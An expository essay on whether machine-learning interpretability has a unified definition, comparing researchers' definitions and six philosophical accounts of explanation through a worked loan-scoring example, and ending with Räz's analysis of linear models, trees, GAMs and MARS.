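# Whether machine-learning interpretability has a unified definition, and what explanation users are owed

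## How interpretability has been defined

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its outputs. Researchers disagree about what that takes. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) counted more than 20,000 publications related to the subject from the previous five years and found little consensus on what the word meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says interpretability "remains an ill-defined concept". The disagreement matters in practice because banks and courts use models when deciding who gets a loan or stays in custody, and the people affected ask for explanations. An explanation answers a question about why or how something happened, here usually why a model gave a certain output. Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum.

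A trained model is a function: for each set of inputs it returns an output. In older, rule-based software a programmer writes the function down. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), programmers specify only how the algorithm learns. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters or weights, usually so that the outputs fit a collection of past cases with known answers. Take a bank that scores loan applications with a model of one line:

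score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − missed payments

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment gets 2 points for income, loses 1 for debts and loses 1 for the missed payment. The total is 0, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom a decision is made using the model's output. The bank is the operator, the party that deploys the model. "User" is a broader term that includes anyone who relies on a deployed model's output or is affected by it.

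A deep neural network also computes a function, but it passes the inputs through many layers of simple units and has vastly more weights than the loan formula. Its developers choose the architecture and the learning procedure, and training sets the weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that this lets the method find solutions few people would have thought of, but also makes the resulting network hard to understand. Beisbart and Räz note that the weights interact in such complicated ways that even scientists who have all of them cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything recognisable in the data. Such a network is called a "black box" because an observer can see its inputs and outputs but cannot easily tell how it gets from one to the other. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite the computer scientist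 Cynthia Rudin's observation that a model its makers understand can also be a black box to everyone else because it is proprietary. Even the bank's one-line loan formula would be a black box to the applicant if the bank kept it secret. Sokol and Flach add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on what the observer already knows.

Developers can respond in two ways. They can build a model that people understand as it stands, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) uses "interpretability" in this sense, to mean that a given person grasps the decision process by considering the model alone. Or they can keep the model they have and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, for instance by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant.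 This does not reduce predictive performance. Its weak point is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model actually computes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a game-playing system whose makers trained a second model to put the first one's strategy into words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing the first model's decisions.

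### The main definitions

Lipton asked why people want interpretability and found that the motives in the literature had little in common: some researchers wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted clues about causes, assurance that a model would work in new conditions, or evidence that it was fair. Lipton thought these motives were connected by a mismatch between what training optimises and what people want once the model is in use. For example, one model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that had kept them alive, and measuring accuracy on past cases would not reveal this problem.

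Because both the motives and the techniques were mixed, Lipton concluded that the word covers several ideas, and separated three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work out the model's output from its input, in reasonable time, by stepping through every calculation. A person can do this for the loan formula but not for a formula of the same type with ten thousand terms. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, the weight on debt takes 0.1 off the score for each extra thousand euros owed. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models like the loan formula, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no comparable guarantee that it would work on a new problem.

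Lipton's wording does not make every simulatable model decomposable. If a model computes a score from income, debt and missed payments, and these are renamed x, y and z, anyone can still compute the score by hand, but no part of the model has an intuitive meaning any more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey, instead treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well.

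Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person, or to put it "in understandable terms". This definition alone does not say what counts as understandable, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They are more precise about why explanation is needed. They trace the need to incompleteness, which means that the engineers' formal version of the problem leaves out something that matters, so nobody can optimise or test for it directly. For example, a bank may want a fair loan model without being able to write down everything that fairness rules out. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has vindicated a system, and one of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance.

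Doshi-Velez and Kim propose using experiments to make the definition concrete. Application-grounded evaluation, the most expensive kind, tests explanations on experts doing their actual work, such as lawyers looking for discrimination in loan decisions. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores a model or an explanation on a formal proxy, such as the number of non-zero weights, and the score is meaningful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one.

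Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define interpretability as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data", so what they want to understand lies largely outside the model. They complain that people had used "interpretation" for everything from designing an experiment to plotting its results. In their definition, knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race will want different information. Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. The model should fit the data (predictive accuracy), the interpretation should capture what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness), and the audience should gain insight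 from it (relevancy). A loan formula that predicted repayment badly would do poorly by these standards, even if a person could compute it easily and it was therefore perfectly simulatable by Lipton's test.

Another definition has the attraction of a ready-made measurement. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their own method picked typical and untypical examples out of a large collection of images. In a pilot study, participants assigned a new animal picture to one of six groups. They got 87.5% right with typical and untypical examples in front of them, and 56% with the unsorted images. There were only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*

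Later authors applied this definition to models in general. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with insurers in mind, words it as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". It also gives a competing definition, which requires the person to "understand the cause of a decision". Someone can predict a decision without understanding its cause. In the loan model, everyone with a missed payment, some debt and an income of 40 or less scores below 1. A clerk who had noticed this from experience could predict the applicant's refusal without knowing any of the weights.

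The definitions disagree about the explanandum, the recipient, the purpose and the test:

| Definition | Explanandum | Recipient | Purpose | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | The model's whole calculation | A person, with no stated expertise | Several, from trust to fairness | Stepping through the calculation in reasonable time |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | One decision, or the model's general patterns | A human, whose needs vary with expertise and available time | Checking what the formal problem leaves out | Experiments with people, or a stand-in that such experiments support |
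| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships in the data | A particular audience | Insight into that audience's problem | Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy, relevancy |
| Kim and colleagues | The method's results | A user | A grasp of complex data | Correct and fast prediction |

Definitions of interpretability are hardest to reconcile when they differ over what is being explained. Beisbart and Räz remark that extracting knowledge about relationships in data is, at least at first sight, different from understanding how a system operates. Even explanations of the model itself can be either local, covering a single output, or global, covering its behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a refused applicant needs a local explanation and someone looking for bias needs a global one. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to state what they mean by it. Some philosophers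 would go further and largely stop using the word, while a more recent proposal bases a single formal definition on prediction.

### What builders, operators and decision subjects ask

Some of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who wants to understand the system. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it, so no system is opaque in itself. To sort out what different people lack, Zednik borrows a set of questions from the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished several levels of explanation for information-processing systems. A what-question concerns which outputs go with which inputs, a why-question the regularity in the world to which that pattern corresponds, a how-question the steps between input and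 output, and a where-question the hardware. Zednik illustrates the difference between what and why with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

Zednik applies the scheme to a loan-risk system. The bank clerk who enters the data asks what-questions about which format the date of birth needs and which output to pass on. The colleague who makes the decision must know that a value of 0.794 means a high risk. Zednik counts this as a why-question because it connects the number to the world. Regulators ask why-questions when they suspect that the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and applicants ask them to learn what led to a refusal, such as a low income. Developers ask how-questions because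 they have to repair and improve the system.

Zednik derives all this from the roles themselves and from a reading of European data-protection law, and did not survey any applicants. One of his supporting arguments is that applicants own their personal data while the company owns the processes that handle that data. But an applicant who suspects a faulty calculation still has an interest in how it was done, even if the company owns the process.

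*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, with skilled creators and users in mind rather than lay people. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Each can exist without the others. Cosmologists discovered previously unknown coding errors by running the same model in two standard software packages and comparing the results. With scores for the risk of reoffending, the problem can be in the data. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, a score that counts prior arrests will carry over that bias, and examining the algorithm or the code will not reveal it.

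The loan applicant might likewise know the formula and trust the program without knowing that the bank's file still listed a debt of 10 that the applicant had paid off. With the correct figure, the score would have been 1, enough for the loan. Creel also objects to Lipton's notion of simulatability because tracing one path from input to output is not enough to understand the model. This is a serious shortcoming for a builder, but it may matter much less to the applicant, whose own path is the one in dispute.

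### How practitioners use the words

Specialists do not share a vocabulary either. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably and without a precise definition. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues put the question to 15 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, between December 2023 and September 2024. The list of participants shows ten in industry and five at universities, but the discussion of the study's limitations gives nine and six.

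Of the 94 experts the researchers approached, 15 took part, all of whom worked with language. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings, so at least two of the seven who considered the words interchangeable must also have linked explainability to outputs. The academics varied more in their usage than the practitioners did. Eleven of the 15 found the explanation methods they used insufficient for their goals. These counts are good evidence that experienced people disagree about the terms, but the sample is too small and specialized to be a reliable measure of how many do.

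### Two questions

Two questions remain: whether a single definition can cover the properties that researchers call interpretability, and what explanation operators owe to the people their models affect. Defining interpretability and requiring it by law may not settle the second question. Beisbart and Räz argue that a right to explanation is arguably aimed at justification, because people want the reasons that support a decision, and a scientific explanation of how the model reached it may not contain them. For example, the loan formula meets Lipton's test of simulatability, and an applicant who has it can check every step, but it doesn't explain why one missed payment should count as much as 20,000 euros of income.

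Beisbart and Räz add that giving the reasons for a decision requires some explanation of it, so the model is still relevant to justification. How much explanation is needed depends partly on what the applicant means to do next. Lipton thought that someone who wants to contest the refusal would need an explanation that makes testable claims, and some way of changing the decision if those claims turn out to be false. Lipton found little in the published work on interpretability that dealt with this.

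## One refused loan explained according to six philosophical accounts

The bank refused the applicant, whose income, debts and missed payment produced a score of 0 instead of the required 1. Philosophers of science disagree about what would make these facts an explanation rather than a description. They mostly had physics and biology in mind when developing their accounts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, they also assumed that scientific explanations have much in common with everyday ones, such as "my knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell". Their accounts should therefore also apply to a refused loan.

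### Laws, statistics and interventions

The modern debate began in 1948 with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their deductive-nomological account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the premises must be true, and at least one of them must be a law of nature that the argument cannot do without. Hempel thought that people understand an event when they see that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. If the bank's rule can stand in for a law, the refusal follows in three lines:

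- Law: score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − missed payments, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 1.
- Facts: the applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment.
- Conclusion: the applicant scores 0 and the bank refuses the loan.

A well-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. The height of the pole and the angle of the sun, together with the laws of light, entail and explain the length of the shadow. But the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun also entail the height of the pole, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. The loan formula can be run backwards in the same way. If the score is 0, the income 40 and the debt 10, then 2 − 1 − missed payments = 0, so there was one missed payment. This argument has the same form as the first one, but it doesn't explain why the applicant missed the payment, as a lost job might.

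A defender of Hempel can reply that explanation requires deduction from a law but also something more, most obviously causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. But Hempel wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws rather than take it for granted, so a defender who adds causation gives up part of Hempel's original plan.

Hempel treated explanations that mention no law, like the one about the inkwell, as sketches of a fuller argument. A letter that says only "you missed a payment" would then be a sketch of the three lines above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who accept such short explanations usually know nothing about the fuller argument, so it is hard to see how that argument could help them understand. The same objection applies to an applicant who has never seen the formula.

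Deductive arguments can also contain irrelevant premises. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, John Jones is a man who takes them, and so John Jones fails to become pregnant. In 1971 Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite only factors that make a statistical difference. Within a population A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

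P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are not part of the explanation. A complete explanation gives the overall probability of the outcome and divides the population into groups until no further factor changes the probability within any group. It then gives the outcome's probability in each group and identifies the group the case belongs to.

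Suppose the bank refuses 30% of its applicants. The model is deterministic, so the division produces just two groups. The bank always refuses applicants who score below 1 and always accepts the rest. Placing this applicant in the first group meets Salmon's standard, but that group also includes people with no income and people with ten missed payments, so we learn little from it about what went wrong in this case.

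The main objection to Salmon's proposal is that different causes can produce the same statistics. Missed payments, low scores and refusals might go together because missed payments lower the score, which leads to refusal. Or a low score might lead to refusal and, separately, make credit more expensive, which leads people to miss payments. In either case, once the score is known, knowing about missed payments doesn't help predict refusal, so we can't tell the two apart from a list of statistically relevant factors. Salmon came to accept that statistics were not enough, and by 1997 he held that statistical relations explain only in combination with the physical processes that connect cause and effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that adding the processes will always settle which causal story is right.

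The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's account, in which one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An intervention changes the first variable in a way that can affect the second only through the first, as when researchers assign a treatment at random. An explanation of an outcome combines a true causal generalization with the facts of the case, and together these must show how the outcome would have differed if the facts had been different.

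The applicant would have scored exactly 1 and received the loan if they had missed no payment, had no debt, or earned €60,000. Whether the applicant can make any of these changes is a separate question. The colour of the applicant's car makes no difference to the score, so it isn't part of the explanation. Woodward's account also avoids the flagpole problem. If a clerk changes the score from 0 to 1, the applicant's payment history stays the same, so the score doesn't explain the missed payment.

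Woodward also asks how much conditions can change before a generalization fails. Hooke's law describes a spring's pull until someone stretches the spring too far. The loan formula works for any income and debt, but only until the bank changes the model.

Critics have called Woodward's definition circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward replies that the account doesn't try to define causation in non-causal terms. An engineer who edits the number of missed payments in a test file needs to know that the edit changes nothing else in the file, but doesn't need to know beforehand whether missed payments affect the score.

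### Parts, patterns and questions

Mechanistic accounts come mostly from the life sciences. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that they produce some effect. To explain how a nerve cell fires, a biologist describes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. In the loan case, the program reads three numbers from the applicant's file. It multiplies the income by 0.05 to get 2 and the debt by 0.1 to get 1. It then subtracts the 1 for the debt and another 1 for the missed payment from the 2, compares the result with the threshold and refuses the loan. Researchers who look for the algorithm inside a neural network want this kind of explanation.

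Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Carl Craver called the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve signal a "mechanism sketch" because it did not specify the molecular workings of the channels. By this standard, perhaps the loan explanation should also describe the computer's circuits. Others think leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and they seem to be right here, because a clerk doing the same calculation with a pencil would get the same score, so the circuits don't matter.

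Michael Strevens's general method for deciding what to leave out is to remove or weaken every premise that the event doesn't need. For an applicant with an income of 40 and one missed payment, the exact debt isn't needed, since any debt at all leads to refusal. Strevens also requires the remaining causes to be similar in their fundamental physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether physics provides an objective basis for judging that similarity.

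Philip Kitcher thought that an explanation of one case has to be part of a system that covers many. On his unificationist account, scientists explain by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and each pattern should tightly limit which arguments fit it. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. The bank's pattern might be "applicant __ has income __, debt __ and __ missed payments, so the score is __ and the bank's decision is __". Filling in this applicant's figures yields the refusal, and the same pattern yields the decision on every other applicant.

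Kitcher's solution to the flagpole problem is that people already explain an object's size by how the object came about. That pattern also covers objects that cast no shadow, so a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add nothing. Similarly, people's finances can explain missed payments even among those who have never applied for a loan and have no score.

This solution works only if derivations in one direction cover more cases than derivations in the other. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' present motions from their future motions as easily as the reverse. The two patterns are equally unified, but only the derivation from present to future seems to explain anything. A unificationist could reply that in basic physics both directions explain equally well. Kitcher could not easily give this reply, because he claimed that ordinary judgements about cause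 and effect come from unification.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question has a topic, here the refusal, and a set of alternatives with which the questioner contrasts it. It also has a relevance relation, which determines what sort of information would count as an answer. The alternatives and the relevance relation depend on the context. The applicant could ask about the same refusal in several ways:

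| Why did the bank refuse this applicant... | Answer |
|---|---|
| rather than a sister with the same income and debt and no missed payments? | The missed payment |
| rather than a colleague with the same debt, one missed payment and an income of 60? | The income |
| this year, when it said yes last year to the same applicant with the same income and missed payment but no debt? | The debt |

Van Fraassen also tells a story in which a tower's shadow explains the tower's height. A guest complains that the shadow spoils tea on the terrace, and the owner explains the shadow by the tower's height. A maid later tells the guest that the owner had murdered the woman he loved and had vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. The tower had to be that tall for its shadow to reach the terrace.

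A similar story can be told about the loan model. Suppose a software tester needs an imaginary applicant who scores exactly 0, and has already entered an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The required score then explains why the file contains one missed payment. Critics reply that the owner's wish for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. The same reply applies to the tester, whose intention to produce a score of 0 came before the file.

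Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected more generally that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so any relation could count as explanatory. An astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. A bank could explain a refusal by the applicant's star sign. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that accepted science rules out such relations, and Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context. But if the theory relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from non-explanations, it offers little help when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something.

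### Explaining and understanding

People can know the correct explanation of something without understanding it. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* quotes the philosopher Henk de Regt's example of a student who may correctly answer that global warming is caused by increased carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but have no idea how the gas warms the planet. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a consistent explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For instance, they might see straight away from the loan formula that paying off debt raises the score. For Strevens, understanding means grasping a correct explanation, and grasping is a psychological state.

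Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher point out in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that, on all these accounts, understanding something requires having an explanation of it but also depends on something else, usually the person who receives the explanation. An explanation can therefore exist even if its recipient doesn't understand it.

### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus and colleagues use this distinction to argue that neural networks have always been explainable. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with experts on 90% of images when using four categories and 94% when using two. To explain one of its classifications in Hempel's way, a researcher would list all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The classification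 then follows by deduction. Erasmus and colleagues make the same case for Hempel's account of statistical explanation, Salmon's later account of causal processes, and mechanistic explanation. They set Woodward's account aside because it requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which in their view concerns how good an explanation is, not whether there is one.

Their main premise is that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complicated. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and a hundred more detailed laws that together entail the first. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network of a million weights, and the network also rejects the applicant. On this view, a printout of the weights and the applicant's data would explain the refusal as fully as the formula did, even though the applicant couldn't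 understand it.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. One method is to cover fewer cases. Their example is the absolute value function |x|, which for positive numbers is simply x. The loan formula also gets shorter if we consider only people with an income of 40 and one missed payment:

score = 1 − 0.1 × debt

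It is now obvious that among these people only those without debt will get a loan. An engineer can also approximate the network by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. Many attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to an output, combine both methods by approximating the network around a single case.

The paper sets out to show that a model can be accurate without being less explainable. But it acknowledges that a decision tree that imitates a useful network tends to be very large, and that making the tree smaller makes it less accurate. So a trade-off remains, but it is between accuracy and understanding.

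Páez calls the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if the explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output.

One of Páez's objections is that the accounts chosen by Erasmus and colleagues explain only particular facts and events, so they might cover a single prediction but not a whole model. This claim is too strong in Hempel's case, because he also wanted to explain general regularities, such as why light obeys the law of refraction. But Salmon (1990) confirms that Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they had no account of how to explain general laws. The argument of Erasmus and colleagues therefore has a gap in explaining whole models, but this doesn't affect the applicant, who wants to know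 about one decision.

Páez also denies that a trained model can serve as a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and Páez considers a model a long list of particular facts about its weights. Yet when discussing the explanandum, Páez calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many possible inputs. The loan formula seems to fit both descriptions, since its three weights are particular facts about one bank's software and it covers every possible applicant. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a law, so this objection is hard to settle.

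The bank's engineers can check whether a description of the weights is true by reading the weights from a file. One further objection is that nobody can do this, because many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. That seems to confuse the settings that fit the data with the one the bank uses. The objection has more force for outsiders, who have no access to the file.

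Páez's point about causes is stronger. Salmon's causal processes are physical, like a moving ball that carries a chalk mark. A network passes numbers from layer to layer, so it has causal processes in Salmon's sense only by analogy. The computer's circuits do carry out physical processes, but these can differ each time the program runs. Páez asks why Erasmus and colleagues didn't use an account like Woodward's, which requires no physical marks. The loan example supports this suggestion, since we can easily say how changing an input would change the score without knowing anything about the hardware.

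Erasmus and colleagues have the better argument about explaining a single decision to someone who has the weights. But their argument proves less than it appears to, because if a printout of a million weights counts as an explanation, a bank that owes the applicant only an explanation could meet that obligation by sending the printout.

Páez would replace the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". People show that they understand a system by what they can do with it, such as predicting what it would do in other cases or repairing it, and researchers can test these abilities. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that Páez describes, participants received advice from a computer system and had to identify the factor that had decided it, then predict the advice in new situations. Telling participants how the advice would have changed under other circumstances improved neither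 ability compared with giving no explanation. Rules helped them identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. The result counts against the view that true answers to Woodward's what-if questions are enough for understanding.

The new name would still not settle who should understand the system or what that understanding should enable them to do. Páez accepts this and expects the answer to vary with context. Erasmus and colleagues face a similar question, because they must decide what makes an explanation understandable to its user before they can say whether an interpretation has succeeded.

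### Which accounts depend on the recipient

Van Fraassen's is the only one of the six accounts in which whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking. Hempel, Salmon and Kitcher all thought an explanation could be correct even if its audience failed to follow it. Kitcher's standard depends on which beliefs scientists accept at a given time, but not on any individual's interests. Woodward connects explanation with the human interest in controlling things, but whether an intervention would change the outcome doesn't depend on who wants to know. Mechanists may stop at the level of detail their field takes for granted, which doesn't depend on one person's needs either.

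On van Fraassen's account, an explanation depends on its recipient in two ways. The first is that the applicant's interests determine whether the question is about the sister or the colleague. Any of the other accounts can allow for this by treating these as different things to explain. The second, which is disputed, is that interests also determine what counts as a good answer once the question is fixed. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that interests can't determine this entirely. If an applicant asks which similar applicants would have received the loan, the answer has to come from the model's boundary between approval and refusal.

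Whether the recipient can follow the explanation is a separate problem. Räz notes that a simplified explanation may mislead a lay person who doesn't know what it leaves out, but listing every omission may bring back the overload that simplifying was meant to prevent. He suggests that an expert could guide the person through the differences, which would cost more than sending everyone the same letter.

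Räz also rejects the view that every explanation has to be contrastive. An applicant can ask which data the bank used, and the answer may reveal that the file is wrong. A contrast can also make the question too narrow. An applicant who asks what would have to change in the file to get the loan is taking the model for granted, but they may have good reason to ask why the bank uses this model when another might have approved the loan.

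## Four simple models and what makes them interpretable

If interpretability is a single property, it should be easiest to find in the models that nearly everyone calls interpretable. Räz looks for it in four of them in *ML interpretability* (2024). He asks only how well a person can grasp the function a trained model computes, and leaves aside how training produced the model and whether its outputs are true of the world. In Zednik's terms, this is a what-question. Räz thinks it has to come first, because people can't understand why a model behaves as it does until they have some idea of how it behaves.

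According to Räz, people grasp a function if they can tell how changing an input changes the output, or if they pass de Regt's test of intelligibility, for instance by reading the function's rough behaviour off a graph. Both abilities come in degrees.

### Linear models and trees

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

In the loan formula, β is 0 and the weights are 0.05, −0.1 and −1. Each weight gives the effect of one input, and the effects add up. With two inputs, the graph is a flat plane. A given change in an input always has the same effect, which is true only of linear models. For example, an extra €10,000 of income adds 0.5 to every applicant's score.

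A decision tree splits cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions and gives every case in a group the same output:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a group, cᵢ is its output, and I is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others. The training procedure chooses the split that most reduces the error on past cases, repeats this within each group, and finally prunes splits that add too little. Suppose the bank used this tree:

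- Income of 50 or less, no missed payments: score 1
- Income of 50 or less, at least one missed payment: score 0
- Income above 50, debt of 20 or less: score 2
- Income above 50, debt above 20: score 0

The applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment, falls into the second group and again scores 0. If only the income rises, the two models respond differently:

| Income | Score from the formula | Score from the tree |
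|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each step adds 0.5 in the formula, but in the tree only the step from 50 to 60 changes the score. Someone who tried just the first step might conclude that income doesn't matter. More income can even lower the tree's score. An applicant with a debt of 30 and no missed payments scores 1 with an income of 50 but 0 with an income of 60.

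The tree is still easy to understand, because a person can follow the splits from the top and see every group. Räz concludes that interpretability has two paradigms. People grasp a linear model from the bottom up, starting with one weight or one small change, and a tree from the top down, starting with the whole division into groups. He finds no mathematical property that could unite them. Linear functions are smooth and never change direction, while small trees usually have jumps and can go up and down. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a model that gives every bank applicant a score of 0.

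Räz considers only models with numerical outputs and leaves classification for later work. That limit matters for the loan because the bank turns the score into a yes or no. Even with the linear formula, the applicant's first €10,000 of extra income doesn't change the refusal, but the second turns it into an approval.

Many credit models also output a probability. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs like a linear model, then converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice has a 10% risk of a bad outcome and Bob 25%. Both raise an input with a weight of 1.61 by one unit, which multiplies their odds by 5. Alice's odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, a risk of about 36%, and Bob's rise from 1/3 to 5/3, a risk of about 63%. If the bank treats 50% as high risk, only Bob becomes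 a high-risk customer, although the change and the published weight are the same for both.

### Curves and interactions

Generalised additive models (GAMs) replace each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Suppose the bank's income curve rises by 0.5 as income goes from 40 to 50, but by only 0.1 from 90 to 100. The effect of a pay rise on the score now depends on the starting income, but still not on debt or missed payments. Because the formula keeps the inputs' contributions separate, a person can study the model one graph at a time, with each graph showing what one input contributes.

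Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use simpler pieces but let inputs interact. The basic piece is a hinge, written (X − t)₊, which equals X − t when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its mirror image is (t − X)₊. The training procedure starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the pair of terms that most reduces the error. A new term can be a hinge or a hinge multiplied by a term already in the model. The procedure then removes the least useful terms. The result might be:

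score = 0.01 × (income − 30)₊ × (20 − debt)₊ − missed payments

The applicant scores 0.01 × 10 × 10 − 1 = 0. An extra 10 of income would add 1 point at the applicant's debt of 10, 2 points with no debt, and nothing with a debt of 20 or more. To understand a MARS model, a person sorts its terms by number of inputs, then plots one-input terms as lines and two-input terms as surfaces.

MARS combines features of the two paradigms, but its measure of simplicity still involves a choice between them. Its hinges divide up the cases as a tree does and have slopes like a linear model. The procedure that chooses the final model penalises both extra variables and extra splits, and Räz points out that no theory settles how to weigh one penalty against the other.

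There may be more than two paradigms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls the class of inherently interpretable models "far from homogeneous" and includes in it nearest-neighbour models, which base a prediction on the most similar stored cases. People presumably understand these models by comparing cases, without using a formula or a tree.

### Four dimensions and no single score

Räz identifies four dimensions that affect how hard a function is to grasp: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the effect of a single input departs from a straight line, and how the inputs interact. A model can be small even when there are many inputs. If a bank's file has 500 entries, a tree with two splits is still small, because a person can ignore the entries it doesn't use. Deep neural networks do badly on all four dimensions, so we can safely rank them as less interpretable than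 the loan formula.

Two models are hard to rank when each is simpler than the other on a different dimension. GAMs rule out interactions but allow complicated curves, while MARS allows interactions but keeps the pieces simple. Ranking models by their interactions alone would also fail. A tree with three levels of splits can combine three inputs in a way that no single graph can show, yet it is easy to follow because each split is simple. Without a way to weigh the dimensions against each other, there is no overall degree of interpretability, and so no threshold above which a model counts as interpretable.

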